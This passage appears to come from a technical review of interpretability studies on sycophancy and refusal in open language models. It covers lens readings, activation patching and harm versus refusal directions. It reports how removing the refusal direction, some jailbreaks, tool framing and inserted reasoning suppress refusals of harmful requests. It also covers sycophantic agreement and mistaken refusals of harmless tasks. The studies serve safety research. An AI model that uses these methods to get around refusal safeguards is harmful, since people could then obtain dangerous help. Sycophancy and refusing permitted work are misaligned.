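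In Llama, the correct option and the user's option had similar average scores through layers 1 to 10, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The scores diverged at layers 16 to 19, with the correct option scoring higher on plain questions and the user's option scoring higher when the prompt included the opinion. The opinion's influence became dominant at about layer 19 in Llama and about layer 22 in Qwen.

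As Wang and colleagues note, the curves show that Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct option when the opinion was present. The later layers therefore had little to displace, at least in terms of answer letters. The paper's title suggests instead that the opinion overrides an answer the model had already reached, as the false labels did in GPT-J.

Feng and colleagues also found a late change using the tuned lens. When Qwen2.5-7B was given no opinion, the gap between the model's own answer and the sycophantic one stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then grew sharply. A tuned lens tends to show answers too early, so seeing a late rise with one is useful support for a late change.

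Wang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the lens's readings for the two versions of each prompt, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was negligible through the early and middle layers and rose steeply only near the end, after the Decision Scores had separated. Wang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy has two stages, first a shift in preference and then a deeper change in the model's representations.

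The delay could instead come from the measures. Suppose the opinion only swaps the logits of B and D. With the invented logits in the table, the divergence between the two versions is 0.44. With the closely spaced logits, it is about 0.00003, even though the Decision Scores are the same for both sets of logits. If scores in Llama are close together in the middle layers and spread out later, a single early shift in preference would show up immediately in the Decision Score but only later in the divergence.

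### Testing the causal claim at the last layer

To test whether late hidden states cause sycophancy, Wang and colleagues used activation patching at the layer where they say the divergence peaks. They put this peak at layer 32 for Llama and 27 for Qwen, although elsewhere in the paper they put Llama's at around layer 23. Copying the hidden state from the plain run into the run with the user's opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. Copying in the opposite direction raised it to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

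But Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, according to the model list of jspace, an open replication of the Jacobian lens. After layer 32, only the normalisation and the output matrix remain, so the hidden state at the last position completely determines the next token's scores. Copying that state from one run to another therefore copies the answer. The swap would have given the same result whether the answer was fixed at layer 5, 19 or 31.

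The reported numbers also look like the result of copying answers. The 47% that patching produced is close to Llama's ordinary agreement rate of 46% to 49% when users stated their expertise and opinion in the first person. If the 36% fall is in percentage points, it leaves about 11%. A model that got a third of the plain questions wrong would agree with the user about that often by chance, because the user's option is one of three wrong ones.

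"Layer 32" may mean the state entering the last layer, with one layer of processing left. Even then, we would still learn almost nothing about the preceding 31 layers.

A more informative experiment would repeat the swap at every layer. For example, a researcher could copy the last position's hidden state from the opinion run into the plain run after layer 12. The remaining 20 layers could still draw on the plain question through attention. If Llama gave its original answer, the copied state did not yet contain a preference for the user's option strong enough to persist through those layers. If the same swap after layer 20 made the model choose the user's option, the state contained such a preference by then. If the swap began to change the answer at around layers 16 to 19, this would be causal support for the Decision Score curves. The experiment would show only when the verdict appears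 at the last position, since earlier tokens could already carry the opinion's influence.

### Reasons that never take the form of a word

The logit lens gives a token a high score when the hidden state lines up with that token's row in the output matrix. Only the last layers need to arrange information this way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that an earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows. An assessment of harm stored this way might slightly shift the scores of thousands of tokens without moving "harmful" or "dangerous" near the top. *PatchLens* (2026) therefore warns that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

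*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt so that the model puts the state's contents into words. Across 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers on whether the model favoured the correct answer. In all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the lens did not. This suggests that an answer shown by the lens is fairly trustworthy, but that failing to find one is weak evidence that the answer is absent.

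Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which a model uses information that even the Jacobian lens doesn't show. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length and had it continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of line length, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the lens's directions for counts in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 token positions and the model answered "46". The same swap then changed its answer to "65".

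The lens can also show a word that is irrelevant to what the model is doing. "Spanish" appeared in the lens while the model continued a Spanish passage, but when the researchers replaced it with "French", the model kept writing in Spanish. The same replacement did change the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in.

In the refusals that Howard and colleagues studied, the logit lens alone would have shown the late "sorry" but missed the information about harm that probes found much earlier. The lens can also miss signals of a user's opinion. To look for the reasons behind a verdict, researchers need probes or directions built from labelled prompts, because these don't require the reason to resemble any word in the vocabulary.

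## Telling harm assessment from refusal

Much of the work on refusal starts from a direction in a model's hidden states that could represent either harm or refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended largely on one direction. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

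They found it with the usual difference of means. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average hidden states of two groups of prompts at the same layer and token position:

r = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

The double bars stand for length, so r always has length 1. To score a new hidden state along r, a researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in r and adds the results. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (2, −3) for harmless ones. Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 3.8 and the harmless average −1.2. A new prompt with the hidden state (4, 2) scores 4.0, which puts it on the harmful side.

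Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so their prompts did not separate harm from refusal. They called the direction they found a refusal direction because of its effect on behaviour, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm assessment from refusal in chat versions of Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3. They had noticed that the models refused harmful requests much less often when the prompt lacked the marker tokens that normally follow the request. These markers are the same for every request, so they add no information about harm. Part of the refusal seemed to form while the model processed them.

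The researchers therefore recorded hidden states at two positions: the last token of the request and the last marker before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by either position. At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the mismatched prompts were closer to.

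| Mismatched group | Closer to, at the last token of the request | Closer to, at the last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Hidden states at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens. In all the models, only the hidden states at the last token of the request sorted by harm both the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. Researchers who record only the final token of the full prompt, as is common, would miss this pattern.

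Alarming vocabulary probably doesn't explain why the requests grouped by harm. Harmless requests that a model refuses tend to sound dangerous, yet here they lay closer to ordinary harmless requests than to harmful ones. The source of the prompts is harder to rule out. If the answered and refused harmful requests came from the same collections, they could have grouped together because they shared a style.

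Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the last marker, which requires no separate refusal signal. The hidden states there might still reflect how harmful the model judges a request to be, and the model might have misjudged the mismatched prompts. If it mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would answer, and the hidden state would lie near those of harmless requests. Likewise, it would refuse a harmless request that it took to be harmful.

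The result at the earlier position is some evidence against this, because the model would have to assess a request correctly at its last token and wrongly a few tokens later. But the grouping shows only what the hidden states correlate with, so Zhao and colleagues needed an intervention to answer the objection.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two. This is weak evidence on its own that the model represents harm and refusal separately, since it could store the same property along different directions at the two positions. Steering harmless requests along either direction also made the models refuse them, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two directions.

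On an ordinary request, a stronger sense of harm and a stronger push to refuse both lead to words such as "Sorry", so the reply doesn't reveal which one caused it. The *reply inversion test* separates them by giving each a different reply. Zhao and colleagues described a request, such as "User wants to make a cake", and asked the model whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A stronger sense of harm should then favour "Certainly", a word the model would normally use to accept a request, while a stronger push towards the language of refusal should favour "No".

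| Request | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (harm added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (harm subtracted) | "No" |

On harmless requests, adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harm direction probably changes the model's assessment of how harmful the request is. If it only produced refusal words in another way, it should have favoured "No" as well. It can't be a general push towards agreement either, because on ordinary requests it produces refusals.

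The bomb example complicates the claim about the refusal direction, because adding that direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, the new answer would mean that the model now considered bomb-making harmless. Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that the direction triggers words that express refusal. This is more plausible, but it means that "No" doesn't reliably show the model's assessment during refusal steering. In the cake example, the model may have answered "No" because it kept its original assessment, or the steering may have produced that answer regardless of the assessment.

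The test is therefore stronger evidence that the harm direction changes the assessment than that the refusal direction does not. A more direct check would be to read the harm signal with a separate probe while steering along the refusal direction. Another would be to swap the two answer words, so that "No" means the request is harmful.

In an online discussion with Zhao and colleagues, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues conceded that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal words that suit the context. They also predicted that if the prompt did not prescribe the two answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". The direction is a verdict signal in that it drives the words of a refusal, but it is still unclear whether it also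 represents a decision to decline.

Some jailbreaks also change the refusal signal but not the harm signal. They moved hidden states at the last marker to the "answered" side, while those at the end of the request stayed on the "harmful" side. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal, so they propose using it in a detector called Latent Guard. But *HARC* (2026), which measured both directions in five model families, reports that some attacks suppress the harm direction and others the refusal direction.

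### When the two directions nearly coincide

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found far more overlap between the harm and refusal directions. They tested eight open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for models that can use software tools. Their harm direction contrasts harmful with benign requests, and their refusal direction contrasts harmful requests that the model refused with those it answered. They took both directions from the last token before the reply, at the deepest layer they probed.

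The cosine between the harm and refusal directions was between 0.76 and 0.97 of its ceiling. The ceiling allows for noise, because two estimates of the same direction, each from half the data, do not match perfectly. If two such estimates had a cosine of 0.90, and the harm and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.72, the result would be 0.80 of the ceiling. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B had the least overlap, at 0.76 and 0.78. Rodríguez and colleagues describe harm and refusal as lying approximately, but not exactly, along one dimension.

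Differences in measurement could account for much of the gap between these figures and the cosine of 0.1 in Llama2. Zhao and colleagues took their harm direction from the end of the request, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues took theirs from the position where Zhao's hidden states grouped by whether the model refused. In chat, most of Rodríguez's models refused nearly all the harmful requests, so a contrast between harmful and benign requests at that position would also reflect a good deal of refusal. The confound is only partial because the models also refused between 30% and 82% of the benign requests in chat, often for lack of tools to carry them out.

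The refusal direction may also partly reflect how harmful a request is, because even among the harmful requests used to estimate it, those a model refuses are likely to be worse than those it answers. The direction is hard to estimate when a model refuses almost everything, because that leaves few answered requests to compare. In chat alone, the researchers could estimate it for only two of the eight models.

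The overlap shows that harm and refusal are hard to distinguish at the last token before the reply, at least with these contrasts, but not whether they were distinct earlier in the prompt. A fair comparison of the two studies would compute both directions at both positions in the same model, using prompts that vary harm and refusal independently.

### The same harm, a different verdict

Despite this overlap, the models' behaviour in the tool study is good evidence that harm assessment and refusal can separate. Rodríguez and colleagues presented the same harmful requests as ordinary chat and as tasks to carry out with tools. All eight models refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in chat but only 9.6% with tools.

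In an intermediate condition, the models could see the tools but were instructed to reply in prose. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, this condition alone produced between 35% and 88% of the total fall. The same system prompt had little consistent effect when no tools were present.

A harm direction computed from chat still separated harmful from benign requests when the models used tools, with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913. The AUROC was 0.809 in Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model refused fewer than one in ten harmful requests in the tool setting. If the direction mainly reflected upcoming refusals, it would have had few to detect.

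The researchers then compared refusal rates at equal harm scores. In chat, most models refused even the harmful requests with low scores. With tools, they tended to answer requests that scored below a threshold and refuse those above it. Refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores.

Harm scores were usually lower in the tool setting. To test whether tools make a request seem less harmful, Rodríguez and colleagues compared the shift in hidden states along the harm direction with the shifts along 400 random directions. In every model, the harm shift fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles of the random shifts, so tools changed the hidden states broadly rather than specifically along the harm direction. The researchers conclude that tools alter how a model converts its assessment of harm into refusal.

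The comparison at equal scores is not exact, however, because a score along one shared direction may capture more of the harm signal in one setting than in the other. Harm directions computed separately for chat and tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same setting reached 0.94 to 0.99. The models also used partly different neurons in the two settings. In seven of the eight models, disabling the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting weakened the signal in that setting more than disabling the neurons selected for the other. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its components.

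The researchers also counted refusals differently in the two settings. They used a second model to judge the chat replies, but in the tool setting they checked whether the model had called the relevant tool. This difference could explain some of the behavioural gap, but a fall of 84 points is too large for it to be the main explanation.

### Several directions for refusal

Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 types of refusal, including those for safety, missing capabilities and requests with too little detail, and reports a different direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for missing capabilities or requests with too little detail.

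Steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing harmless requests. The paper explains this with features extracted from the hidden states. The different types of refusal share a core set of features, and each type also has its own features, which influence the style of the reply.

These results are compatible with a single verdict signal accompanied by different reasons, as is the overlap that Son and colleagues found between refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge. But removing single directions left other components of refusal in place, so the shared part may span more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that a cone built from several directions describes refusal better than a single direction does.

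Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across risk categories and that harm directions varied more. They looked only at risky requests, while the 11 types cover a much wider range of reasons to refuse. This may be enough to explain the difference in results.

### Mistaken refusals and the task

Maskey and colleagues used their harmless tasks on sensitive text to compare correct refusals with mistaken ones in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed two directions at each layer:

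correct refusal = refused harmful − answered harmless

mistaken refusal = refused harmless − answered harmless

The cosine between the two types of refusal was 0.41 at layer 17. Maskey and colleagues interpret this as partial overlap and conclude that the two types have different geometry.

A low cosine between correct and mistaken refusals could also come from harm alone, with no difference in the refusal signal. The first contrast changes both harm and refusal, while the second changes refusal and keeps the requests harmless. If refusal contributes the same component to both contrasts, and harm adds a perpendicular component to the first, the cosine would be 0.41 when the harm component is about 2.2 times as long as the refusal component.

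The researchers also found that mistaken refusals varied by task. At layer 12, hidden states grouped strongly by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. The mistaken refusals lay among the answered prompts for the same task, not near the refused harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues had instead found that, at the last marker, refused harmless requests were closer to refused harmful ones. Their requests were plain instructions, though, so no repeated task wording could dominate the distances between hidden states. Layer 12 may also be too early, since refused and answered prompts within a task were most separated at a later layer.

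An intervention provides some evidence that the task matters. Suppressing the general direction for correct refusal lowered mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also lowered correct ones from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted for the task eliminated mistaken refusals and left correct refusals at 30%. The general direction clearly affects both types of refusal, so they must share some mechanisms. The better result from adjusting for the task shows that a more selective correction is possible, but it doesn't show that each task has its own refusal mechanism.

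The original experiment had only 48 mistaken refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. The other harmless tasks produced none, so comparisons between tasks rest mainly on these two. However, the researchers found similar grouping by task in small Qwen and Gemma models, and they extended their Llama prompts to twelve tasks. They also replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a prompt the model answered. Even the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals, which suggests that no single head controls them.

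### When the harm direction forms

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, the harm signal could exist before the model learns to refuse. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, looked for this signal in 39 saved versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting point to the finished chat model. They used harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca to compute directions for seven categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and one for harm in general. All the directions came from layer 15, which gave the best separation in the finished model.

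The first measurements were misleading because the AUROC was already very high near the random starting point, before the model could have learned anything about harm. Even an untrained network produces different hidden states for different words, and the two collections use different words. Rewriting the test prompts with new vocabulary lowered the early AUROC in some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but it stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy.

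A better test used harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same sentence structure. The untrained model then scored close to chance, and AUROC rose during training roughly as expected. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, scores were again high early in training, so sentence structure, like vocabulary, can reveal the label. An untrained copy of the model is a useful control for any harm probe, because nothing the probe detects in it can be a learned assessment.

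How closely each category's direction aligned with the general harm direction changed sharply in the first few thousand training steps, then remained fairly stable. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to general harm, while privacy and, to a lesser extent, hate speech stayed further away. The categories did not merge into one harm direction, consistent with the variation that Zhao and colleagues found. Some of this structure was already present in the randomly initialized model, so part of it probably reflects the words in the prompts.

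Maruyama and Pace took directions from earlier versions of the model and used them to steer the finished chat model, to find out when the directions became useful. Directions from the earliest versions made its output incoherent or, after rescaling, failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onward, in a training stage of at least 900,000 steps, changed refusal predictably with small amounts of steering. The model had not yet been trained as a chat assistant at that stage, which is some evidence that it learns to represent harm first and that refusal training later uses this representation. However, the pretraining text could also have contained examples of refusals.

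The directions changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example conversations. Directions computed after this stage also had a much stronger effect on refusal. Maruyama and Pace suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more sensitive to harm. Another possible explanation is that harm and refusal are confounded, so the later directions may also include a refusal signal.

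Strengthening the harm signal through steering made the chat model refuse nearly everything in some runs, while weakening it reduced refusals only modestly. The researchers take this asymmetry as a sign that harm is one of several inputs to refusal. But the model refused only about 31% of the mixed test prompts without steering, so refusals could rise by about 69 percentage points and fall by no more than 31. Even so, the modest reduction means that the model still refused many prompts when the harm signal was weaker, and something else in the hidden states must have sustained those refusals.

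## Testing what the refusal decision uses

When a user asks for help embezzling money from an employer, a model could represent the harm to the employer, the dishonesty and the betrayal of trust, and it might call the plan wrong if asked for its opinion. Its refusal could depend on all of these considerations or on only one.

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) traced refusal backwards by calculating how small changes to early-layer hidden states would alter the refusal signal. They found features that matched the content of each prompt. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tested a similar link between content and refusal, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model. They looked for "detection heads", whose attention shifts towards the harmful word, and "refusal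 heads", whose output during the reply lies along the refusal direction.

Copying the detection heads' output from the harmless run into the harmful one weakened the refusal heads' contribution. In five of six models, this closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two runs, and copying in the opposite direction closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In the sixth, Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%.

In most of these models, then, the refusal signal depends partly on the information the detection heads carry. But Chu and colleagues chose those heads because they attend to words such as "bomb", so the swap may replace everything the model has computed about the word, not just its assessment of harm. To find out which of that information affects the refusal signal, researchers have to patch only part of a hidden state.

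### Moral content, judgment and refusal

Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo-3-7B, as part of a study of four models. The experiment relies on four signals, each based on the difference between two groups' average hidden states:

| Signal | Groups compared | Token position |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Moral and neutral passages | Average over the passage |
| Harm | Harmful and harmless versions of a request | End of the request |
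| Refusal | Requests the model refuses and requests it answers | Marker just before the reply |
| Judgment | Cases the model is about to approve of and cases it is about to condemn | Marker just before the reply |

The moral passages come from three datasets: short stories, fables and everyday statements. Each dataset gives one direction, and the *moral subspace* contains every combination of the three. Judgment, like refusal, is a verdict signal, but for a different choice. If the same moral content changes both signals, refusal draws on what the model uses to tell right from wrong.

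"Moral" may be too narrow a label for these signals. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compared moral judgments with judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence in 14 models. The attention heads that changed moral answers accounted for the same share of the effect on the other kinds of judgment. The models represented which standard applied, but removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent in most of the models tested. Reblitz-Richardson's moral subspace comes from contrasting moral passages with neutral ones, so it could partly represent good and bad in general.

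The moral and refusal signals form at different times. During OLMo's pretraining on general text, the cosine similarity between its moral subspace and the one it had at the end of pretraining rose from 0.869 after 1,000 steps to 0.999. Later chat training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees. By contrast, the chat model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the pretrained model, compared with up to about 0.07 by chance. Chat training therefore seems to have created most of the refusal direction.

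Independent work supports part of this account. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pretrained models with their chat versions. Harm was about as readable before chat training as after it. Feed-forward blocks favoured refusal words more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and this gap was larger after chat training in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the gap before chat training and 64% after. Weng and colleagues measured the gap with a version of the logit lens, which detects refusal only once it resembles output words, so they probably overstate how late refusal forms.

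### Why the overlap was likely to be low

In OLMo, only 0.10 of the refusal direction's length lies within the moral subspace. A low figure was likely in advance, because hidden states vary in far fewer ways at the marker before the reply than within a request, so this is weak evidence that refusal does not depend on most moral content.

The *participation ratio* estimates how many dimensions the variation really occupies. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the hidden states along their main independent directions:

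participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 16/4, or 4. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

At the marker, the ratio is 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, it is 9.4 or 12.8, depending on how the calculation scales the hidden states. The ratio is higher at the last content token before the markers, where it is 62.8 in OLMo, 42.4 in Qwen and 97.3 in Llama.

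The marker is the same token in every prompt, so its hidden state varies only with what attention heads bring from earlier tokens. Much of the moral detail in a passage may not be represented there. The heads could also convert moral content into a different direction. Refusal could then depend on that content without overlapping the directions that represent it in the passage.

A control shows that the overlap measure fails at OLMo's marker. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took one moral direction at a time and measured how much of its length lay in the space defined by the others. Moral directions should score high on this test, but at the marker they scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions drawn to match the variation there scored as high as 0.56. A low score at the marker therefore can't show that moral content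 is absent.

The refusal and judgment directions both come from the marker, so comparing them avoids this problem. Their cosine is 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. As with OLMo's 0.10, unrelated directions could have cosines this high by chance, so these figures don't establish the active separation that Reblitz-Richardson infers for OLMo and Llama.

The refusal signal comes from many parts of the model, so researchers can't inspect a single source instead. In OLMo, the most important attention head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. Feed-forward blocks supply 38% of the whole signal at layer 16. None of the ten leading heads carries mainly harm or mainly moral content. These results fit Maskey and colleagues' finding that patching one head rarely reverses a mistaken refusal. In their smaller test on ten correct refusals, patching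 a single head reversed none of them.

### Patching a few directions at a time

The causal test uses "request twins", similarly worded requests with opposite moral standing. One twin might ask how to embezzle funds and the other how to manage them honestly. If h is the hidden state in one run and h′ is its counterpart in the twin's run, an ordinary patch replaces h with h′. A restricted patch changes h only along k chosen directions:

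restricted patch = h + Pₖ(h′ − h)

Here Pₖ keeps only the part of the difference along those k directions. If h is (1, 4), h′ is (3, 9) and the only chosen direction is the first axis, the result is (3, 4).

The *transfer coefficient* R(k) compares the two patches by how far each moves the refusal or judgment score:

R(k) = change from the restricted patch / change from the full patch

If the full patch lowers the refusal score by 0.08 and the restricted patch lowers it by 0.02, R(k) is 0.25. A value near 0 means the chosen directions contain almost none of the information the verdict depends on, and a value of 1 means they reproduce the full effect.

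To choose the directions, Reblitz-Richardson analysed the differences between moral passages and their neutral partners and ranked up to 16 directions by how much of the variation in those differences each explains. This set is wider than the three-direction moral subspace. The main result pools 42 pairs of twins:

| k | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer | 95% interval for refusal | Smaller of 0.25 and judgment transfer |
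|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 0.25 |

Judgment transfer keeps rising as the patch includes more moral content, while refusal transfer stops rising after three directions. Random directions transfer almost nothing, however many are patched. The judgment results serve as a control because they show that the patch carries moral content that can affect a verdict.

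The last column is a rule that Reblitz-Richardson fitted to the refusal values:

refusal transfer ≈ the smaller of 0.25 and judgment transfer

At k = 1, judgment transfer is the smaller number, so the rule predicts 0.05. From k = 3 onwards it predicts 0.25, which is within 0.03 of every measured value. This close fit adds little to the table, because the ceiling of 0.25 is roughly the average of the last three refusal values, which are flat. Judgment transfer affects the prediction only at k = 1, where the rule predicts about twice the measured value.

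### How much of refusal is harm

Patching the harm direction alone gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, slightly more than patching all 16 moral directions together. In the first 23 pairs, patching harm alone had nearly the same effect as patching the three-direction moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on harm and not on the broader moral content that judgment uses. With harm removed, patching the moral subspace still moved the refusal score about half as much as before, but this was below the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect.

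The harm direction reproduces only a third of the full effect, and about three-quarters lies outside the 16 moral directions. The rest could come from aspects of harm that one direction misses, or from differences in topic and wording between the twins. The experiment therefore supports the claim that harm is the main moral content refusal uses, but not that refusal depends on harm alone. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that a persona signal in the late layers of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 also affects whether the model expresses a refusal.

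The difference between refusal and judgment is less certain than it looks from the two curves. The study gives no interval for the gap at each k. In a direct comparison using the three-direction subspace, judgment transfer was 0.21 higher, but the 95% interval (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. A calculation made in advance suggested that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. At k = 8 and k = 16, the refusal intervals lie below the judgment values, but this comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the judgment values.

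Of the 42 pairs, 23 are from the original set, and Reblitz-Richardson added the other 19 to repeat the test. Refusal transfer in the new pairs was 0.05, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20. The pattern is similar, but these values are too uncertain to settle the question on their own. The judgment values come from pairs common to both runs, so the repeat did not retest judgment, and some of the gap could reflect differences between the prompts.

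The gap also depends on the layer. The main result comes from layer 16 of 32; at layer 12, refusal transfer was 0.43 and judgment transfer was 0.53. These values measure movement along internal directions, not changes in what OLMo wrote. On a separate set of requests with increasingly harmful intent, OLMo refused only about 17% of requests even at the most severe level.

Another experiment on OLMo makes the separation between refusal and judgment less clear. Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from the hidden states at layer 16 while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 74, and no refusals became answers. Removing any of five random directions changed nothing. Judgment may therefore feed into refusal, or the judgment direction may include part of another signal that does.

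Removing the refusal direction in the same way also raised the number of refusals, to 78, as 33 answers became refusals and 17 refusals became answers. This may be because removal sets every request's score along the direction to zero, which does not necessarily favour answering. Removing the direction from the model's weights instead, as Arditi and colleagues had done, eliminated refusals in OLMo.

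Reblitz-Richardson first concluded from 11 pairs that refusal used features outside the moral subspace, then revised this with 23 pairs to say that the subspace transferred less of the effect than the full patch. The conclusion about harm came only with the test of increasing k. The planned analysis was published in advance and each amendment was dated, which makes the work easier to assess, but the same author designed the prompts, ran the repeat and interpreted the results. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

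### Other model families

Refusal seems to use different content in different models. The transfer values for Qwen come from 19 pairs at layer 14 of 28, and those for Llama from layer 12 of 32:

| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Harm direction alone | What refusal seems to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Mainly harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.12 higher | 0.38 | Unresolved |
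| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Broad moral content |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Harm, by correlation only |

In Llama, refusal transfer was about as high as judgment transfer, and the harm direction alone accounted for much less. This is evidence that Llama's refusal uses broad moral content. But the harm direction may be a poor measure of harm in this model. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply inversion test on Llama, steering along the harm direction reversed no answers, while some random directions of the same size reversed more than half. If the harm direction captures only part of Llama's assessment of harm, some of the content that seems broad could also be about harm.

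Qwen's refusal used more than the single harm direction, but the 95% interval for the gap between its refusal and its judgment ran from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. With more pairs, Qwen's result could move closer to either OLMo's or Llama's.

Reblitz-Richardson measured Llama at layer 12 because it seems to commit to refusing before layer 16. The test patches harmful content into a milder request, then does the reverse. At layer 16, adding harmful content raised Llama's refusal score by 0.142, while removing it lowered the score by only 0.014, too little to distinguish from zero. The asymmetry between the two effects is:

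A = (|adding| − |removing|) / (|adding| + |removing|)

For Llama, A is (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014), or 0.82. At layer 12, where removing harmful content still lowered the refusal score, A was −0.28, with a 95% interval that narrowly included zero. The apparent one-way effect came from measuring at too late a layer. In OLMo and Qwen, removing harmful content still lowered the refusal score at the main layer tested, so the refusal decision seems to be settled at that layer or later.

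Llama's early commitment applies only to refusals, though. By layer 16, a coming refusal was hard to weaken, but adding harmful content at that layer still raised the refusal score when the model was on course to answer.

The evidence that GPT-OSS uses harm to decide whether to refuse comes from the angles between directions, not from patching. At the end of the request, its refusal and harm directions have a cosine of 0.977, but the contrasts that define them use overlapping groups of prompts, so the directions would be similar anyway. During its reasoning, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content that excludes harm.

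GPT-OSS can also reverse its verdict while reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that argued for the opposite verdict and let the model continue. The model then refused all 7 harmless requests and answered 6 of 10 harmful requests that it normally refused. A repeat on the same 10 harmful requests reversed 5 refusals. An earlier version of the test reversed none of 7 refusals, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as a third, so it doesn't show that GPT-OSS can move only towards refusal. The internal refusal score also moved towards answering, but about one in five random directions showed a shift as large, so only the replies are good evidence of reversal.

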